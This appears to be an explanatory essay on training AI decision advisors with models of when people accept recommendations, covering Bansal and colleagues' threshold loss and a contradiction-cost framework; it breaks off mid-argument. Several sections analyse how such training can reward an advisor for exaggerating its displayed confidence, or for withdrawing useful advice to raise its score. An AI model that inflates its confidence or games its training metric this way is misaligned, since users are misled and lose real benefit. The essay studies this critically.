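# Training AI advisors with a model of when people accept their recommendations

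## How an advisor differs from a system that decides

An AI advisor recommends a decision to a person, who makes the final one. Software may suggest refusing a loan or mark a scan as suspicious, but a loan officer or doctor decides, and can override the recommendation, that is, decide against it. Developers usually train advisors for standalone accuracy, the share of cases the AI would get right if people always followed its recommendations. They can instead train for team utility, which is the value of the final human decisions minus a penalty for human effort, or equivalently minimise team loss. This requires an acceptance model, which gives the probability that a person follows a recommendation in a given case. Developers either assume this model or estimate it from data.

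The German breast cancer screening programme is a large working example of an AI advisor. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently, and if either finds them suspicious, a conference of readers decides whether to call her back. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 12 sites where radiologists could choose to read with an AI system, Vara MG. When the software rates an examination as highly suspicious, it shows an alert only if the radiologist has read the images and judged them unsuspicious. The alert marks the region in question and prompts the radiologist to accept or reject the suggestion. Among 260,739 women in the AI group, the alert appeared in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists accepted it in 1,077 of them, a little under half, and 204 of those women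 turned out to have cancer. They rejected it in the other 1,156, and it will take years of follow-up to learn how many of those rejections were right. The median reading time was 99 seconds for examinations in the alert category, against 30 seconds for those the software left unclassified.

If a radiologist rejects an advisor's alert, it doesn't change the verdict, however accurate it was, whereas a system that decides doesn't need the radiologist's acceptance. Vara tags the least suspicious examinations as "normal", but radiologists still read them. They sent 8,032 of these examinations to the conference anyway and found 20 cancers among them. Eisemann and colleagues then recalculated the results as if the tag were final and nobody read the tagged examinations. In this hypothetical arrangement, reading work fell by 56.7% and the cancer detection rate was 16.7% above the control group's,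 compared with 17.6% above it in the real arrangement, but no radiologist could catch a mistaken tag.

The imaginary arrangement is a form of deferral, in which the system decides some cases and hands the others to a person. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) describe the standard loss function for training such a system, which uses the loss from the system's answer on cases it keeps and the loss from the person's answer on cases it hands over. If all mistakes count equally, the best rule is to hand over a case exactly when, given what the system can observe, the person is more likely to be right than the most probable answer is. Online content moderation now commonly works in a similar way, with a model removing obvious violations and people judging ambiguous posts.

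A system that defers does not need to account for whether a person will listen to it, because it either decides a case itself or hands it over. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, distinguish deferral from advice by who takes the initiative. In deferral the system triggers the hand-over, while in the advisory setting users choose when to rely on the AI, based on their own sense of where it is reliable. The person still decides even when the system controls what they see. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, train a policy that chooses, case by case, whether to show someone supporting information such as a model's prediction, but the person makes the decision either way. The developer of an advisor therefore has to predict the division of labour, which the developer of a deferring system can choose.

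*Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (2023) uses "defer" for an action in which the AI gives no advice. This is not deferral in the sense above, because the person would have made the decision anyway. A clearer name is "selective advice", since the system withholds advice when showing it is not expected to help.

### Advice before and after a first judgement

Vara gives advice at two different moments. The "normal" tag appears in the worklist before the radiologist opens the images, and the alert comes after the radiologist has reached a verdict. Formal work on advisors also differs in when the advice comes. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) defines the setting as a repeating cycle in which a case arrives, the AI suggests an action, the person then decides, and a reward follows that depends on the decision and on costs such as the time it took. In *The Value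 of AI Advice*, Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) instead have the AI advise after the expert has judged, an order they describe as common in high-stakes practice. Their example is ClearRead Xray, used at hundreds of institutions, which offers its diagnostic advice once the physician has made an initial interpretation.

Whether people see an AI's recommendation before or after making their own judgment affects how often they accept it. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Some saw the AI's output together with the image, and the rest had to record a provisional diagnosis before seeing it. Those who recorded a diagnosis first agreed with the AI less, whether or not it was right, and rarely revised their diagnosis. The extra step did not lengthen the task. The study did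 not settle which order is better. The AI was more accurate than the participants, but those who saw its output immediately gained only slightly in accuracy because they also accepted some of its errors.

An advisor can also wait until the person asks for advice. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, had 80 lay participants judge whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. When advice was available only on request, participants asked for it in about 27% of trials. They agreed with the AI more often when they had asked for its advice than when the advice appeared automatically with the photographs, but their overall accuracy was no different.

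The radiologists' reluctance to revise a recorded diagnosis could be sound vigilance or stubbornness. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, a randomized experiment with preservice teachers, allows for both, because a first answer gives people something to check the advice against but also commits them to that answer even when the advice is better.

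For training, the meaning of "the person's own decision" depends on whether the person judges the case before or after seeing the advice. If they judge first, their decision is on record, and accepting means switching away from it. Psychologists study advice-taking this way, and *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022) used the same arrangement with more than 1,100 crowdworkers, who answered each question, saw advice, and answered again. If the advice comes first and the person accepts it, their own decision is hypothetical, and accepting may have spared them the work of reaching one. The cost of effort therefore takes two forms: a solving cost for working out a case oneself, and a disagreement cost for reconciling advice with a judgement already made.

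### The team loss

One formula covers both orders. Write *m* for the AI's recommendation in a case, *h* for the person's own decision, *y* for the right answer, and *p* for the probability that the person accepts. Then, averaging over cases:

**team loss = average of [ *p* × loss(*m*, *y*) + (1 − *p*) × loss(*h*, *y*) ] + average cost of effort**

Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, derive the part in brackets and later add a penalty for every recommendation that contradicts the person. They define *p* as the probability that the person accepts a contradicting recommendation. The definition doesn't need to cover other recommendations, because when *m* and *h* agree, the two losses are equal and *p* has no effect.

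The second term in the brackets does not depend on the AI, so Wolczynski and colleagues drop it when they search for the best model. The remaining term is the model's own loss, with each case weighted by how likely the person is to accept the recommendation. A mistake that the person would override adds nothing to this loss. Dropping the second term assumes that a rejected recommendation does not affect the person's own judgement. This assumption is safest when the person has recorded their judgement before seeing the advice. When the advice comes first, it is a real simplification, because a radiologist who sees the AI's opinion beside an image may not reach the verdict they would have reached alone.

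An example shows how much the weighting can matter. Half of all cases are easy for the person, who gets 90% of them right unaided, and half are hard, where the person gets 50% right. One candidate advisor, Model G, is a generalist that is right on 90% of the easy cases and 60% of the hard ones. The other, Model S, is a specialist that is right on 60% of the easy cases and 80% of the hard ones. For now, effort carries no penalty.

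| When the person accepts | Team accuracy with G | Team accuracy with S |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 75% | 70% |
| On hard cases only | 75% | 85% |
| Half the time, at random | 72.5% | 70% |

The first row shows standalone accuracy, which is (90 + 60)/2 for G and (60 + 80)/2 for S. In the second row, the person handles the easy cases alone with 90% accuracy, so S's lower accuracy on those cases doesn't affect the team's score. The team scores (90 + 80)/2 with S and (90 + 60)/2 with G. The third row averages the model's accuracy with the person's on each type of case. With G, the averages are 90% on easy cases and 55% on hard ones, which gives 72.5% overall. With S, they are 75% and 65%, which gives 70%.

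An ideal deferring system would also achieve the results in the second row, by keeping the hard cases and handing the easy ones to the person. (With G, the person and the AI do equally well on the easy cases, so it doesn't matter who takes them.) The system's developer could impose that division and choose S. A developer who chooses S for an advisor must rely on people to divide the cases that way themselves. If they instead accept every recommendation, the team scores 70%, the same as the person alone.

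### Why a constant acceptance rate changes nothing

In the third row the person rejects half of all advice, and G still has the lower team loss. More generally, the model that is better alone is also better in the team if *p* is the same positive number in every case and the penalty for effort is the same for both models. When one model's team loss is subtracted from the other's, the person's own losses and the effort penalty cancel, leaving the average of *p* × (loss of the first model − loss of the second). Because *p* is constant, this average is *p* times the difference in standalone loss, so it has the same sign as that difference whether the acceptance rate is 95% or 5%. At a rate of zero the models tie because nobody is using them.

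So a general reluctance to take advice is no reason to train a different advisor, because it reduces the differences between advisors without changing their ranking. A developer therefore cannot tell from an overall acceptance rate alone, such as the 48% for Vara's alerts, which of two models would serve radiologists better. The proof covers only separate decisions in which the person either accepts or overrides the advice. It does not automatically extend to people who move part of the way towards advice, or to a series of decisions where one rejection alters the cases that follow. And if contradiction itself takes effort, a model that contradicts people more often has an added disadvantage that does not cancel out when models are compared.

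Acceptance can therefore change the ranking only if it varies, as it can from case to case. In the example, S overtakes G once the person accepts recommendations on hard cases more than 1.5 times as often as on easy ones. At acceptance rates of 60% on hard cases and 40% on easy ones, the two tie at 73%. The person's own accuracy does not affect this threshold, but it does affect whether an advisor is worth having at all. It also matters indirectly if people accept more readily on cases they are bad at, though they may not if they do not know where they are weak.

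Acceptance can also depend on the advice itself. For example, a person might recognise a right recommendation on sight and always accept it, but otherwise use their own judgement. If each case has many possible answers, so that spotting a wrong one does not reveal the right one, and the person's errors are unrelated to the model's, the team is wrong only when both the person and the model are wrong. S then gives the higher team accuracy, 93% to 89.5%, even though the person applies the same rule to easy and hard cases.

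Real acceptance varies in both ways. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that people's use of advice depended on their confidence in their first answer, the confidence expressed in the advice, and whether the advice agreed with that answer. This gives a reason to ask which advisor is better, but it does not show that acceptance varies enough in any particular workplace to reverse a ranking of advisors.

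### When one model is best everywhere

Standalone accuracy and team utility don't conflict if one model has the lowest loss on every case. Suppose a third model scored 90% on easy cases and 80% on hard ones. It would match or beat G and S on both, and because acceptance probabilities are never negative, it would do at least as well as either however the cases were weighted. The conflict arises only when a model must do worse on some cases to do better on others. Bansal and colleagues therefore tie the problem to models with a fixed inductive bias, meaning a limited family of patterns they can represent. For example, a classifier that can only draw a straight line between two groups may have to misclassify some cases, and team utility depends on which ones. More flexible models trained on more data should face this tradeoff less often.

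"Every case" has to be read strictly, however, because a model can make the best possible predictions from the data it has and still not be the best advisor. A doctor who has treated a patient for years knows things that aren't in the software's data, and may accept its suggestions mainly when the patient's history is unremarkable. The most useful recommendation for a given scan is then the one most often right among patients with that scan and unremarkable histories, which may differ from the one most often right for that scan overall.

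The argument also assumes that people would accept the two models equally often in the same case. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, drop that assumption. In their account, people ignore the AI's advice where they feel sure, but the more often it contradicts them there, the less they trust it where they feel unsure. The person in the earlier example is sure on the easy cases and unsure on the hard ones. One model is perfect on the easy cases and 80% right on the hard ones. A second copies the person on the easy cases, including their errors, and is 79% right on the hard ones. The first is more accurate on both, but it contradicts the person in 10% of the easy cases, so under this rule the person accepts its advice in only 90% of the hard cases. The person and model together are then right in 77% of the hard cases with the first model and 79%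 with the second.

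## A user who accepts whenever the AI is confident enough

Acceptance affects the choice of advisor only if it varies. Under one simple rule, the user accepts a recommendation when the AI's displayed confidence is above some threshold and otherwise works out the case alone. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing AI for Teamwork*, derived this rule from a table of payoffs and built a loss function on it. They published the paper in 2021 under the title *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, with new results, some of which weaken its main claim.

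### From payoffs to a threshold

The advisor assigns a probability to each possible answer, recommends the most probable one, and displays that probability as its confidence. The user then accepts the recommendation or solves the case alone. The payoffs below use β for the mistake penalty and λ for the solving cost.

| | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 1 | −β |
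| Solve | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

Bansal and colleagues make five assumptions:

1. The user either accepts the recommendation as it stands or solves the case, with nothing in between.
2. A right decision earns 1 and a wrong one costs β, which is at least 1.
3. Solving costs λ and accepting costs nothing.
4. The user is equally accurate on every case, and has a probability *a* of being right when solving.
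5. The user is rational, and takes the displayed confidence to be the true probability that the recommendation is right.

The first and third rule out a quick check, such as glancing at the scan to see whether the AI's suggestion is absurd. The fourth removes the variation in human skill that made the specialist model attractive in the earlier example. Every case is equally hard for the person, so whether they accept depends only on the confidence the AI displays.

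Suppose that number is *q*. A user who believes it expects *q* − (1 − *q*)β from accepting and *a* − (1 − *a*)β − λ from solving. Accepting is at least as good when (1 + β)*q* ≥ (1 + β)*a* − λ, so the user accepts whenever

***q* ≥ *c*, where *c* = *a* − λ/(1 + β)**

The threshold *c* is λ/(1 + β) below the user's own accuracy *a*. This gap is how much accuracy the user will give up to avoid the work, so it grows with the solving cost and shrinks as the mistake penalty rises.

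A user who is always right when they solve a case (*a* = 1), with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, has a threshold of 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. Accepting a recommendation at confidence 0.8 is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, while solving is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the user accepts even though they would be more accurate alone. The one-in-five chance of an error lowers the expected reward by 0.4, because an error turns a reward of 1 into a penalty of 1, but accepting saves 0.5 in effort. At confidence 0.7, accepting is worth only 0.4, so the user solves the case.

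A less accurate user may accept every recommendation. When there are only two possible answers, the AI's confidence in the one it recommends is never below 0.5. With the same λ and β, anyone whose own accuracy is 75% or less has a threshold of 0.5 or lower, so they never solve a case themselves. Since they accept every recommendation, acceptance can't change the ranking of advisors. This user model therefore gives a reason to train a different advisor only when the person is fairly good at the task.

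### Why training stalls

To turn the rule into a loss, Bansal and colleagues assign a value to each training case. If the user accepts the recommendation, the value is (1 + β)*t* − β, where *t* is the probability the advisor gave to the right answer. If the user solves the case, the value is (1 + β)*a* − β − λ, or equivalently (1 + β)*c* − β, whatever the advisor recommended. So, apart from a change of scale, the advisor scores *t* when the user accepts and *c* when the user solves the case.

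With two possible answers and the numbers used above, the expected utility looks like this:

| Probability given to the right answer | What the user does | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | Accepts a wrong recommendation | −1 to −0.5 |
| Between 0.25 and 0.75 | Solves the case | 0.5 |
| 0.75 to 1 | Accepts a right recommendation | 0.5 to 1 |

The value is constant across the middle band and drops sharply at its lower edge. When an advisor's confidence in a wrong answer rises from 74% to 76%, the value for that case falls from 0.5 to −0.52, because the user now accepts the answer instead of solving the case themselves.

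Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a model's parameters in whatever direction reduces the loss, so it cannot make progress when every case is in the flat band. A new model with random parameters is unsure about every case, so all its cases fall in that band. In the first experiments, the loss never changed. Bansal and colleagues solved this by starting from a model they had already trained to convergence with log-loss, a standard loss equal to −log *t* for each case. That model is confident enough about some cases that small adjustments to its parameters change the loss.

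*Double Ramp Loss Based Reject Option Classifier* (2013) describes a loss with a similar flat stretch. It is designed for classifiers that can decline to answer, and it is constant over the region where the classifier declines. Another way to make a model concentrate on the cases users accept is to reweight the training cases, but the weights would depend on the confidence of the model being trained. When Bansal and colleagues considered alternating between retraining and reweighting, their initial analysis suggested that the process would oscillate.

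Training that starts from the accurate model may never move far from it. On the datasets where the new loss brought no improvement in 2020, the retrained model made the same predictions as the model it started from. Switching to Adam, another common optimiser, did not help. Training can also fail in the opposite way, by pushing every case into the flat band, where there is no slope to bring any of them out again.

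An appendix to the paper describes a less rational user who, with a small probability ε, ignores the threshold and chooses at random between accepting and solving. This user accepts confident recommendations with probability 1 − ε/2 and unconfident ones with probability ε/2. The slope in the middle band is then ε/2 times the slope elsewhere, because an unsure recommendation now has some chance of becoming the final decision. This slope makes such users easier to train for than perfectly rational ones.

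### What retraining changed

Bansal and colleagues ran their experiments on two artificial datasets and four real ones. The artificial datasets, Scenario1 and Moons, have two features each, and they designed Scenario1 to illustrate their argument. Of the real datasets, German and Fico contain credit data, Recidivism contains criminal justice records, and Mimic contains hospital data. On each dataset they trained a linear model (logistic regression) and a small neural network with two hidden layers of 50 and 100 units. They trained each model with log-loss and again with the team loss, and averaged the results over 150 runs. The experiments had no human participants and simulated the user with the threshold rule.

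The 2020 version reports the following changes when the team loss replaces log-loss:

| Dataset | Features | Examples | Linear: accuracy | Linear: utility | Network: accuracy | Network: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario1 | 2 | 10,000 | −0.16 | +0.165 | −0.04 | +0.008 |
| Moons | 2 | 10,000 | −0.01 | +0.020 | 0.00 | +0.007 |
| German | 24 | 1,000 | −0.004 | +0.009 | −0.02 | +0.003 |
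| Fico | 39 | 9,861 | 0.000 | 0.000 | +0.01 | +0.018 |
| Recidivism | 13 | 6,172 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.00 | +0.001 |
| Mimic | 714 | 21,139 | 0.000 | +0.001 | 0.00 | +0.003 |

The only large gain came from the linear model on Scenario1, the dataset built to show the effect. As expected, the retrained model made more mistakes on cases where it was unsure, which the user solves anyway, but was confident enough for the user to accept its recommendation in more cases. On Moons, the linear model instead became more accurate on the cases the user accepts, but made fewer predictions with confidence above 0.95. The user still benefits because they accept at 0.8 just as readily as at 0.99.

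The published version reports a similar result for Scenario1. In its table, the linear model's expected utility rises from 0.524 to 0.626 while its accuracy falls by 0.165. The paper's text gives the new utility as 0.606, which would make the gain 0.082 instead of 0.102, but utility rises either way.

Besides expected utility, the published version reports empirical utility, which measures the actual results of the final decisions. Empirical utility was lower for the retrained model than for the standard one in 9 of the 12 comparisons.

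### Expected and empirical utility

The two measures differ on accepted cases. Suppose a perfectly calibrated advisor displays 80% confidence on a group of cases, so it is right on 80% of them, and the user accepts every recommendation. With β = 1, four in five cases earn 1 and one in five loses 1, which gives an empirical utility of 0.6. Expected utility instead uses the probability the advisor gave to the right answer. That probability is 0.8 when the advisor is right, so the case counts for 0.6, and 0.2 when it is wrong, so the case counts for −0.6. The average is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36.

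Solving the task alone is worth 0.5 to the user, so the user gains by accepting this advisor's recommendations. But the advisor gets a higher training score if it lowers its confidence to 70% and leaves the user to solve the task.

The expected utility formula treats the advisor's probability for the right answer as the chance that the final decision is right. But once the right answer is known, an accepted recommendation is either right or wrong. Averaging over many cases already accounts for how often each answer occurs, so applying the advisor's probability to each case as well counts the uncertainty twice.

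The advisor can also raise its training score by exaggerating. If it displays 100% on the same cases without changing any recommendations, its expected utility rises from 0.36 to 0.6. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) credits Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, to devise a score that forecasters could not raise by being dishonest. A score is "proper" if forecasters do best on average by reporting the probabilities they believe. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that paying an expert the probability they gave to the actual outcome is improper, while paying the logarithm of that probability is proper.

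Empirical utility doesn't reward exaggeration in this way, but it is too coarse to train on directly. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out that threshold-based scores cannot distinguish between two forecasts on the same side of the threshold. If confidences of 0.8 and 0.99 are both above the threshold, they lead the user to the same decision and so to the same payoff. Small changes to the model therefore don't change empirical utility unless a case crosses the threshold or the recommendation flips, so the gradient is almost always zero and gradient descent can't use it to improve the model.

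A model with complete freedom could satisfy both measures by displaying 100% confidence wherever its recommendations are right at least 75% of the time and less than 75% elsewhere. Expected and empirical utility would then agree, and the user would accept exactly the right cases, though the displayed confidence would be badly wrong. A linear model has to pass through the confidences in between, where a calibrated advisor needs to reach about 85% before an accepted case scores better than one the user solves, even though the user would be happy to accept from 75%.

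In the 2020 version, Bansal and colleagues shift the expected utility so that its lowest value is zero, then take its logarithm. This makes the loss on accepted cases the same as log-loss apart from a constant. Log-loss is proper, so the advisor can no longer lower its loss on accepted cases by exaggerating its confidence. But the loss on a solved case becomes −log *c*, and a calibrated advisor now has to be about 92% confident before accepting gives a lower loss than solving, which widens the gap between what the user wants and what the training favours.

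The measures can disagree, as in this example of three calibrated advisors with λ = 0.5, β = 1 and a perfectly accurate user. The expected utilities are the values before any logarithm is applied.

| Advisor's confidence | Accuracy | Expected utility | Empirical utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74% on every case | 74% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% on every case | 80% | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 95% on half the cases, 50% on the rest | 72.5% | 0.655 | 0.70 |

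The advisor with mixed confidence is the least accurate but the most useful by both measures, because the user accepts the half of its recommendations that it is confident about and solves the rest. The claim that the most accurate AI may not be the best teammate is therefore true under this rule. But expected utility ranks the advisor that is 80% confident throughout below the one that is 74% confident throughout, whose recommendations the user never accepts. Training on expected utility can therefore increase it by replacing a useful advisor with a useless one.

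The experiments support the claim much less strongly than the arithmetic does. A rise in expected utility shows that the optimiser worked, but it is little evidence of how the user fares. Empirical utility fell in nine of twelve comparisons, so the simulated user would usually have been better off with the standard model. In 2020 Bansal and colleagues suggested that their gains on real data were small either because there was little room for improvement or because the optimiser was failing to find it. The double counting is a third possible reason, and a better optimiser would make it worse.

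### The advisor nobody accepts

The clearest case is the linear model on Fico, a dataset from a 2018 machine learning challenge. In the published version, the retrained model is never confident enough for the user to accept a recommendation. Its empirical utility is 0.500, the same as that of a perfectly accurate person working alone, after the deduction for solving the task. The standard model reached 0.575.

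Bansal and colleagues describe this as the model learning that its expected utility was lower than the person's, and they note that the retrained model still improves expected utility, "although for different reasons". The withdrawal is sensible by that measure, but it reduces what the user earns by 0.075 per case, which is all of the benefit the standard model brought. The same withdrawal happened on Recidivism.

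These datasets are vulnerable because the linear model is right on only about 73% of Fico cases and 68% of Recidivism cases, so many of its accepted recommendations probably lie in the range where accepting benefits the user but lowers the training score. Once the model is unsure about every case, it stays that way because the flat band has no gradient for training to follow.

In the 2020 version, the same model on the same data didn't change at all. That version reports a single utility figure, 0.58 for the standard model on Fico, which is close to the empirical 0.575 in the published version, so it may also be empirical utility. If so, the two sets of experiments differ on more than Fico, because utility never fell by even 0.001 in the first and fell nine times in the second. Either way, whether the team loss improves an advisor, leaves it unchanged or disables it seems to depend on training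 details unrelated to the user.

### Other users and other penalties

Bansal and colleagues also varied the person's accuracy and the mistake penalty. They retrained the model at each setting, so these results concern advisors whose developers know the user's accuracy and the stakes. They can't tell a developer how an advisor trained for one kind of user would do with another. The settings they discuss imply very different thresholds, here with λ at 0.5 throughout:

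| Person's accuracy (*a*) | Mistake penalty (β) | Acceptance threshold (*c*) | Value of solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 1 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| 100% | 7 | 0.94 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 500 | 0.999 | 0.5 |

With a person who is right 80% of the time, the linear models on Fico and Recidivism no longer withdrew. They became more accurate on the cases the user accepts, as intended. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a less accurate person leaves more room for the AI to help. A second reason is that solving is now worth only 0.1 in the training score, so a calibrated advisor needs a confidence of about 66% to beat that in expected utility, compared with 85% when the person is perfect. More cases reach this lower threshold, so withdrawing offers less benefit.

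In 2020 the difference between the two losses peaked at a different mistake penalty β on each dataset. With large penalties, the standard model sometimes left the team worse off than the person alone, as the linear model did on Fico at β = 7 and the neural network did on Mimic at β = 500. On Recidivism, the team loss brought utility back up towards the person's own level as the penalty grew.

This last result counts in favour of the team loss if the utility is empirical. A rational user can't lose by accepting recommendations that are right as often as the display claims, because each one is worth at least as much as solving the problem alone. If the team does worse than the person alone, the standard model must have been overconfident on the cases that matter, and an advisor that withdraws is better than one that misleads at β = 500. If the figures are expected utilities, even a perfectly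 calibrated advisor could fall below the person's level, and the apparent danger might be an artefact of the measure.

Bansal and colleagues looked for properties of the data that might explain the uneven gains. The number of features made no clear difference. They also balanced the two datasets in which positive cases were rare, German and Mimic, and reported that this increased the gain in both. In their figures, however, the gain rose for one model and fell for the other on each dataset. On German, it rose from 0.003 to 0.024 for the neural network and fell from 0.009 to 0.004 for the linear model. On Mimic, it rose from 0.001 to 0.002 for the linear model and fell from 0.003 to 0.002 for the neural network. All of these changes except the first are 0.005 or less.

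### Whether users would go on trusting the score

The user in this model trusts the displayed confidence, and training changes that confidence. Training produced more high-confidence predictions on Scenario1, fewer very confident ones on Moons, and none that the user would accept on Fico. Nothing in the expected utility formula keeps the displayed confidence in line with the AI's accuracy, so it matters whether real people notice a mismatch and how they respond.

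Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with 126 people who chose which of three cities a photograph showed. Participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's suggestion with a percentage confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its average confidence was 70% in one, 80% in another and 60% in the third.

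| Average confidence shown | Participants who adopted the advice | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

The middle column gives the average rate at which participants adopted the advice. Participants responded to the displayed confidence, as the threshold rule requires, but most didn't notice when it was wrong. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised the problem. With either error, they lost a good part of the benefit. The experiment fits the worked example almost exactly. A user with a threshold of 0.75 should solve cases on which the AI is right 70% of the time, because accepting is worth 0.4 and solving is worth 0.5. If the display reads 80%, the same user accepts, expecting 0.6 but getting 0.4.

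In a second experiment with another 126 participants, Li and colleagues told each group whether its AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave feedback on every practice question. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the fault. But they also trusted the AI's predictions less, although their accuracy hadn't changed, and rejected good advice. Their results did not improve significantly overall. An advisor trained to exploit users' acceptance of confident advice therefore loses some of that acceptance if users have to be warned about its confidence.

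These participants had already answered before they saw the advice, so accepting it didn't save them the work of solving the problem. People might rely on a high confidence score even more readily when accepting does save them that work, as in the setting Bansal and colleagues describe, but this experiment can't show whether they would.

The model also keeps the threshold fixed, although trust changes with experience. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar et al., 2023), people bet on an AI's answers over a series of questions. Even a few wrong answers given with inaccurate confidence damaged their trust and their performance, and the trust recovered very slowly. An advisor that exaggerates its confidence could do well under the assumed rule for a while and then lose the acceptance its training score depends on.

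Honest confidence is not always enough for the best decisions when people also use their own judgement. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, confirm that a threshold is the best rule if the decision depends only on the AI's calibrated confidence. But a doctor usually weighs the AI's confidence against their own opinion. The AI's 80% can be correct on average over all patients and still be too high for the patients the doctor is worried about and too low for the others. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that in some such situations no sensible rule is optimal, where a sensible rule never becomes less inclined to act when both the doctor and the AI become more confident that action is warranted. The model avoids this difficulty by giving the user a fixed accuracy *a*, so the user has only the AI's confidence and a constant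 to go on.

People would have to learn the threshold, whereas the rational user knows *a*, λ and β and applies the rule from the first case. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) studies a decision-maker who must learn the best policy, and proves that this can take less experience if the AI's confidence is perfectly aligned with the decision-maker's own. A training method that reshapes the AI's confidence without regard to the person's does not make the policy easier to learn in this way.

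Bansal and colleagues warn that following the policy they studied could be unsafe in real settings, where people tend to trust confident recommendations with little deliberation and an AI can fail in unexpected ways after conditions change. They also expect that users with a poorly calibrated AI will learn to judge it by something other than its confidence. Tesla drivers, for example, often override Autopilot because of the road or the weather. A developer could account for this by making the loss constant on cases where users are known to take over, but the loss would then have more flat regions and training would be harder.

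### Later losses of this kind

Later work still trains for the team's result but models the user differently. Mahmood, Lu and Yin, in *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance* (2024), object that real people are neither rational nor uniformly accurate, and make acceptance depend on the person's confidence in their own judgement. This also removes the flat band. The person's confidence doesn't change as the model trains, so the developer can fix the weight of each case beforehand and use an ordinary weighted loss. Wolczynski and colleagues keep the AI's confidence as one influence on acceptance, but add the person's own confidence and estimate the probability of acceptance instead of deriving it from payoffs. Amin and colleagues (2026) also call the rationality assumption strong, and derive a loss that accounts for the trust an AI loses by contradicting people.

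## What checking advice costs, and when to withhold it

Under the threshold rule, accepting a recommendation saves the person the solving cost λ, even if they would have reached the same answer alone. In Wolczynski and colleagues' model, the expert has already judged the case when the advice arrives, so accepting it saves no work. Advice that agrees with the expert changes nothing, but if it contradicts them, they incur the disagreement cost α whether or not they accept it.

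The ranking of two advisors can depend on which kind of effort we count. Suppose each case has two possible answers, and a person working alone gets 20 of every 100 wrong. A broad advisor gives a recommendation in all 100 cases. It differs from the person's own answer in 20 of them, and is right in 12 of those and wrong in 8. A narrow advisor gives a recommendation in only five cases, differs from the person's answer in all five, and is right in four. The person accepts every recommendation. The table shows how much each advisor improves on the person alone, in units of one wrong decision, if either kind of effort counts a quarter as much as a wrong decision.

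| Benefit per 100 cases | Broad advisor | Narrow advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in wrong decisions | 4 | 3 |
| Total benefit with a solving cost of 0.25 | 29 | 4.25 |
| Total benefit with a disagreement cost of 0.25 | −1 | 1.75 |

With a solving cost, the broad advisor saves the person work worth 25 wrong decisions, which dwarfs the difference in accuracy. With a disagreement cost, its 20 contradictions cost 5 and prevent only 4 errors. (The solving cost here is the same as in the earlier examples, where λ was 0.5 and a wrong decision lowered the payoff by 2.)

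Training with λ therefore favours an advisor that is often confident enough for people to accept its recommendations, while training with α favours one that rarely contradicts people. The choice between them should depend on whether people see the advice before or after doing the work themselves. A radiologist who must read the images anyway saves no time by accepting an opinion afterwards. Both considerations apply to some products, such as Vara's, whose "normal" tag could save reading time but whose alert can only add work.

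### When a contradiction is worth its cost

Wolczynski and colleagues call their framework REV-AI, for "reliable and value-maximizing" AI. Its loss for a single case is the earlier team loss with α as the cost of effort, charged when the recommendation *m* differs from the person's own decision *h*:

**loss = *p* × loss(*m*, *y*) + (1 − *p*) × loss(*h*, *y*) + α if *m* differs from *h***

If a wrong decision costs 1 and α is 0.1, ten contradictions cost as much as one wrong decision. In their 2022 paper, Wolczynski and colleagues compare this with double reading, in which a second radiologist reads every image. Double reading improves accuracy, but hospitals in the United States have not widely adopted it because of doubts about its cost-effectiveness. Wolczynski and colleagues add that experts who face too many contradictions may start to ignore the system altogether.

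An advisor can avoid the cost of checking by withholding its advice, which leaves the person's decision unchanged. Suppose the decision is yes-or-no, either kind of error carries a loss of 1, and the advice contradicts the person's answer. Let *q* be the probability that the advice is right. Since one of the two answers must be right, *q* is also the probability that the person is wrong, and therefore the expected loss from withholding the advice.

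If the advisor gives the advice, the person switches with probability *p* and is then wrong with probability 1 − *q*. Otherwise they keep their answer and are wrong with probability *q*. The expected loss is *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q* + α, which simplifies to *q* − *p*(2*q* − 1) + α. This is lower than *q* only if

***p*(2*q* − 1) > α**

The term 2*q* − 1 is the chance that switching corrects an error minus the chance that it introduces one. Multiplying by *p* allows for the person not switching at all. With α = 0.1, the less likely the person is to accept, the more reliable the advice must be:

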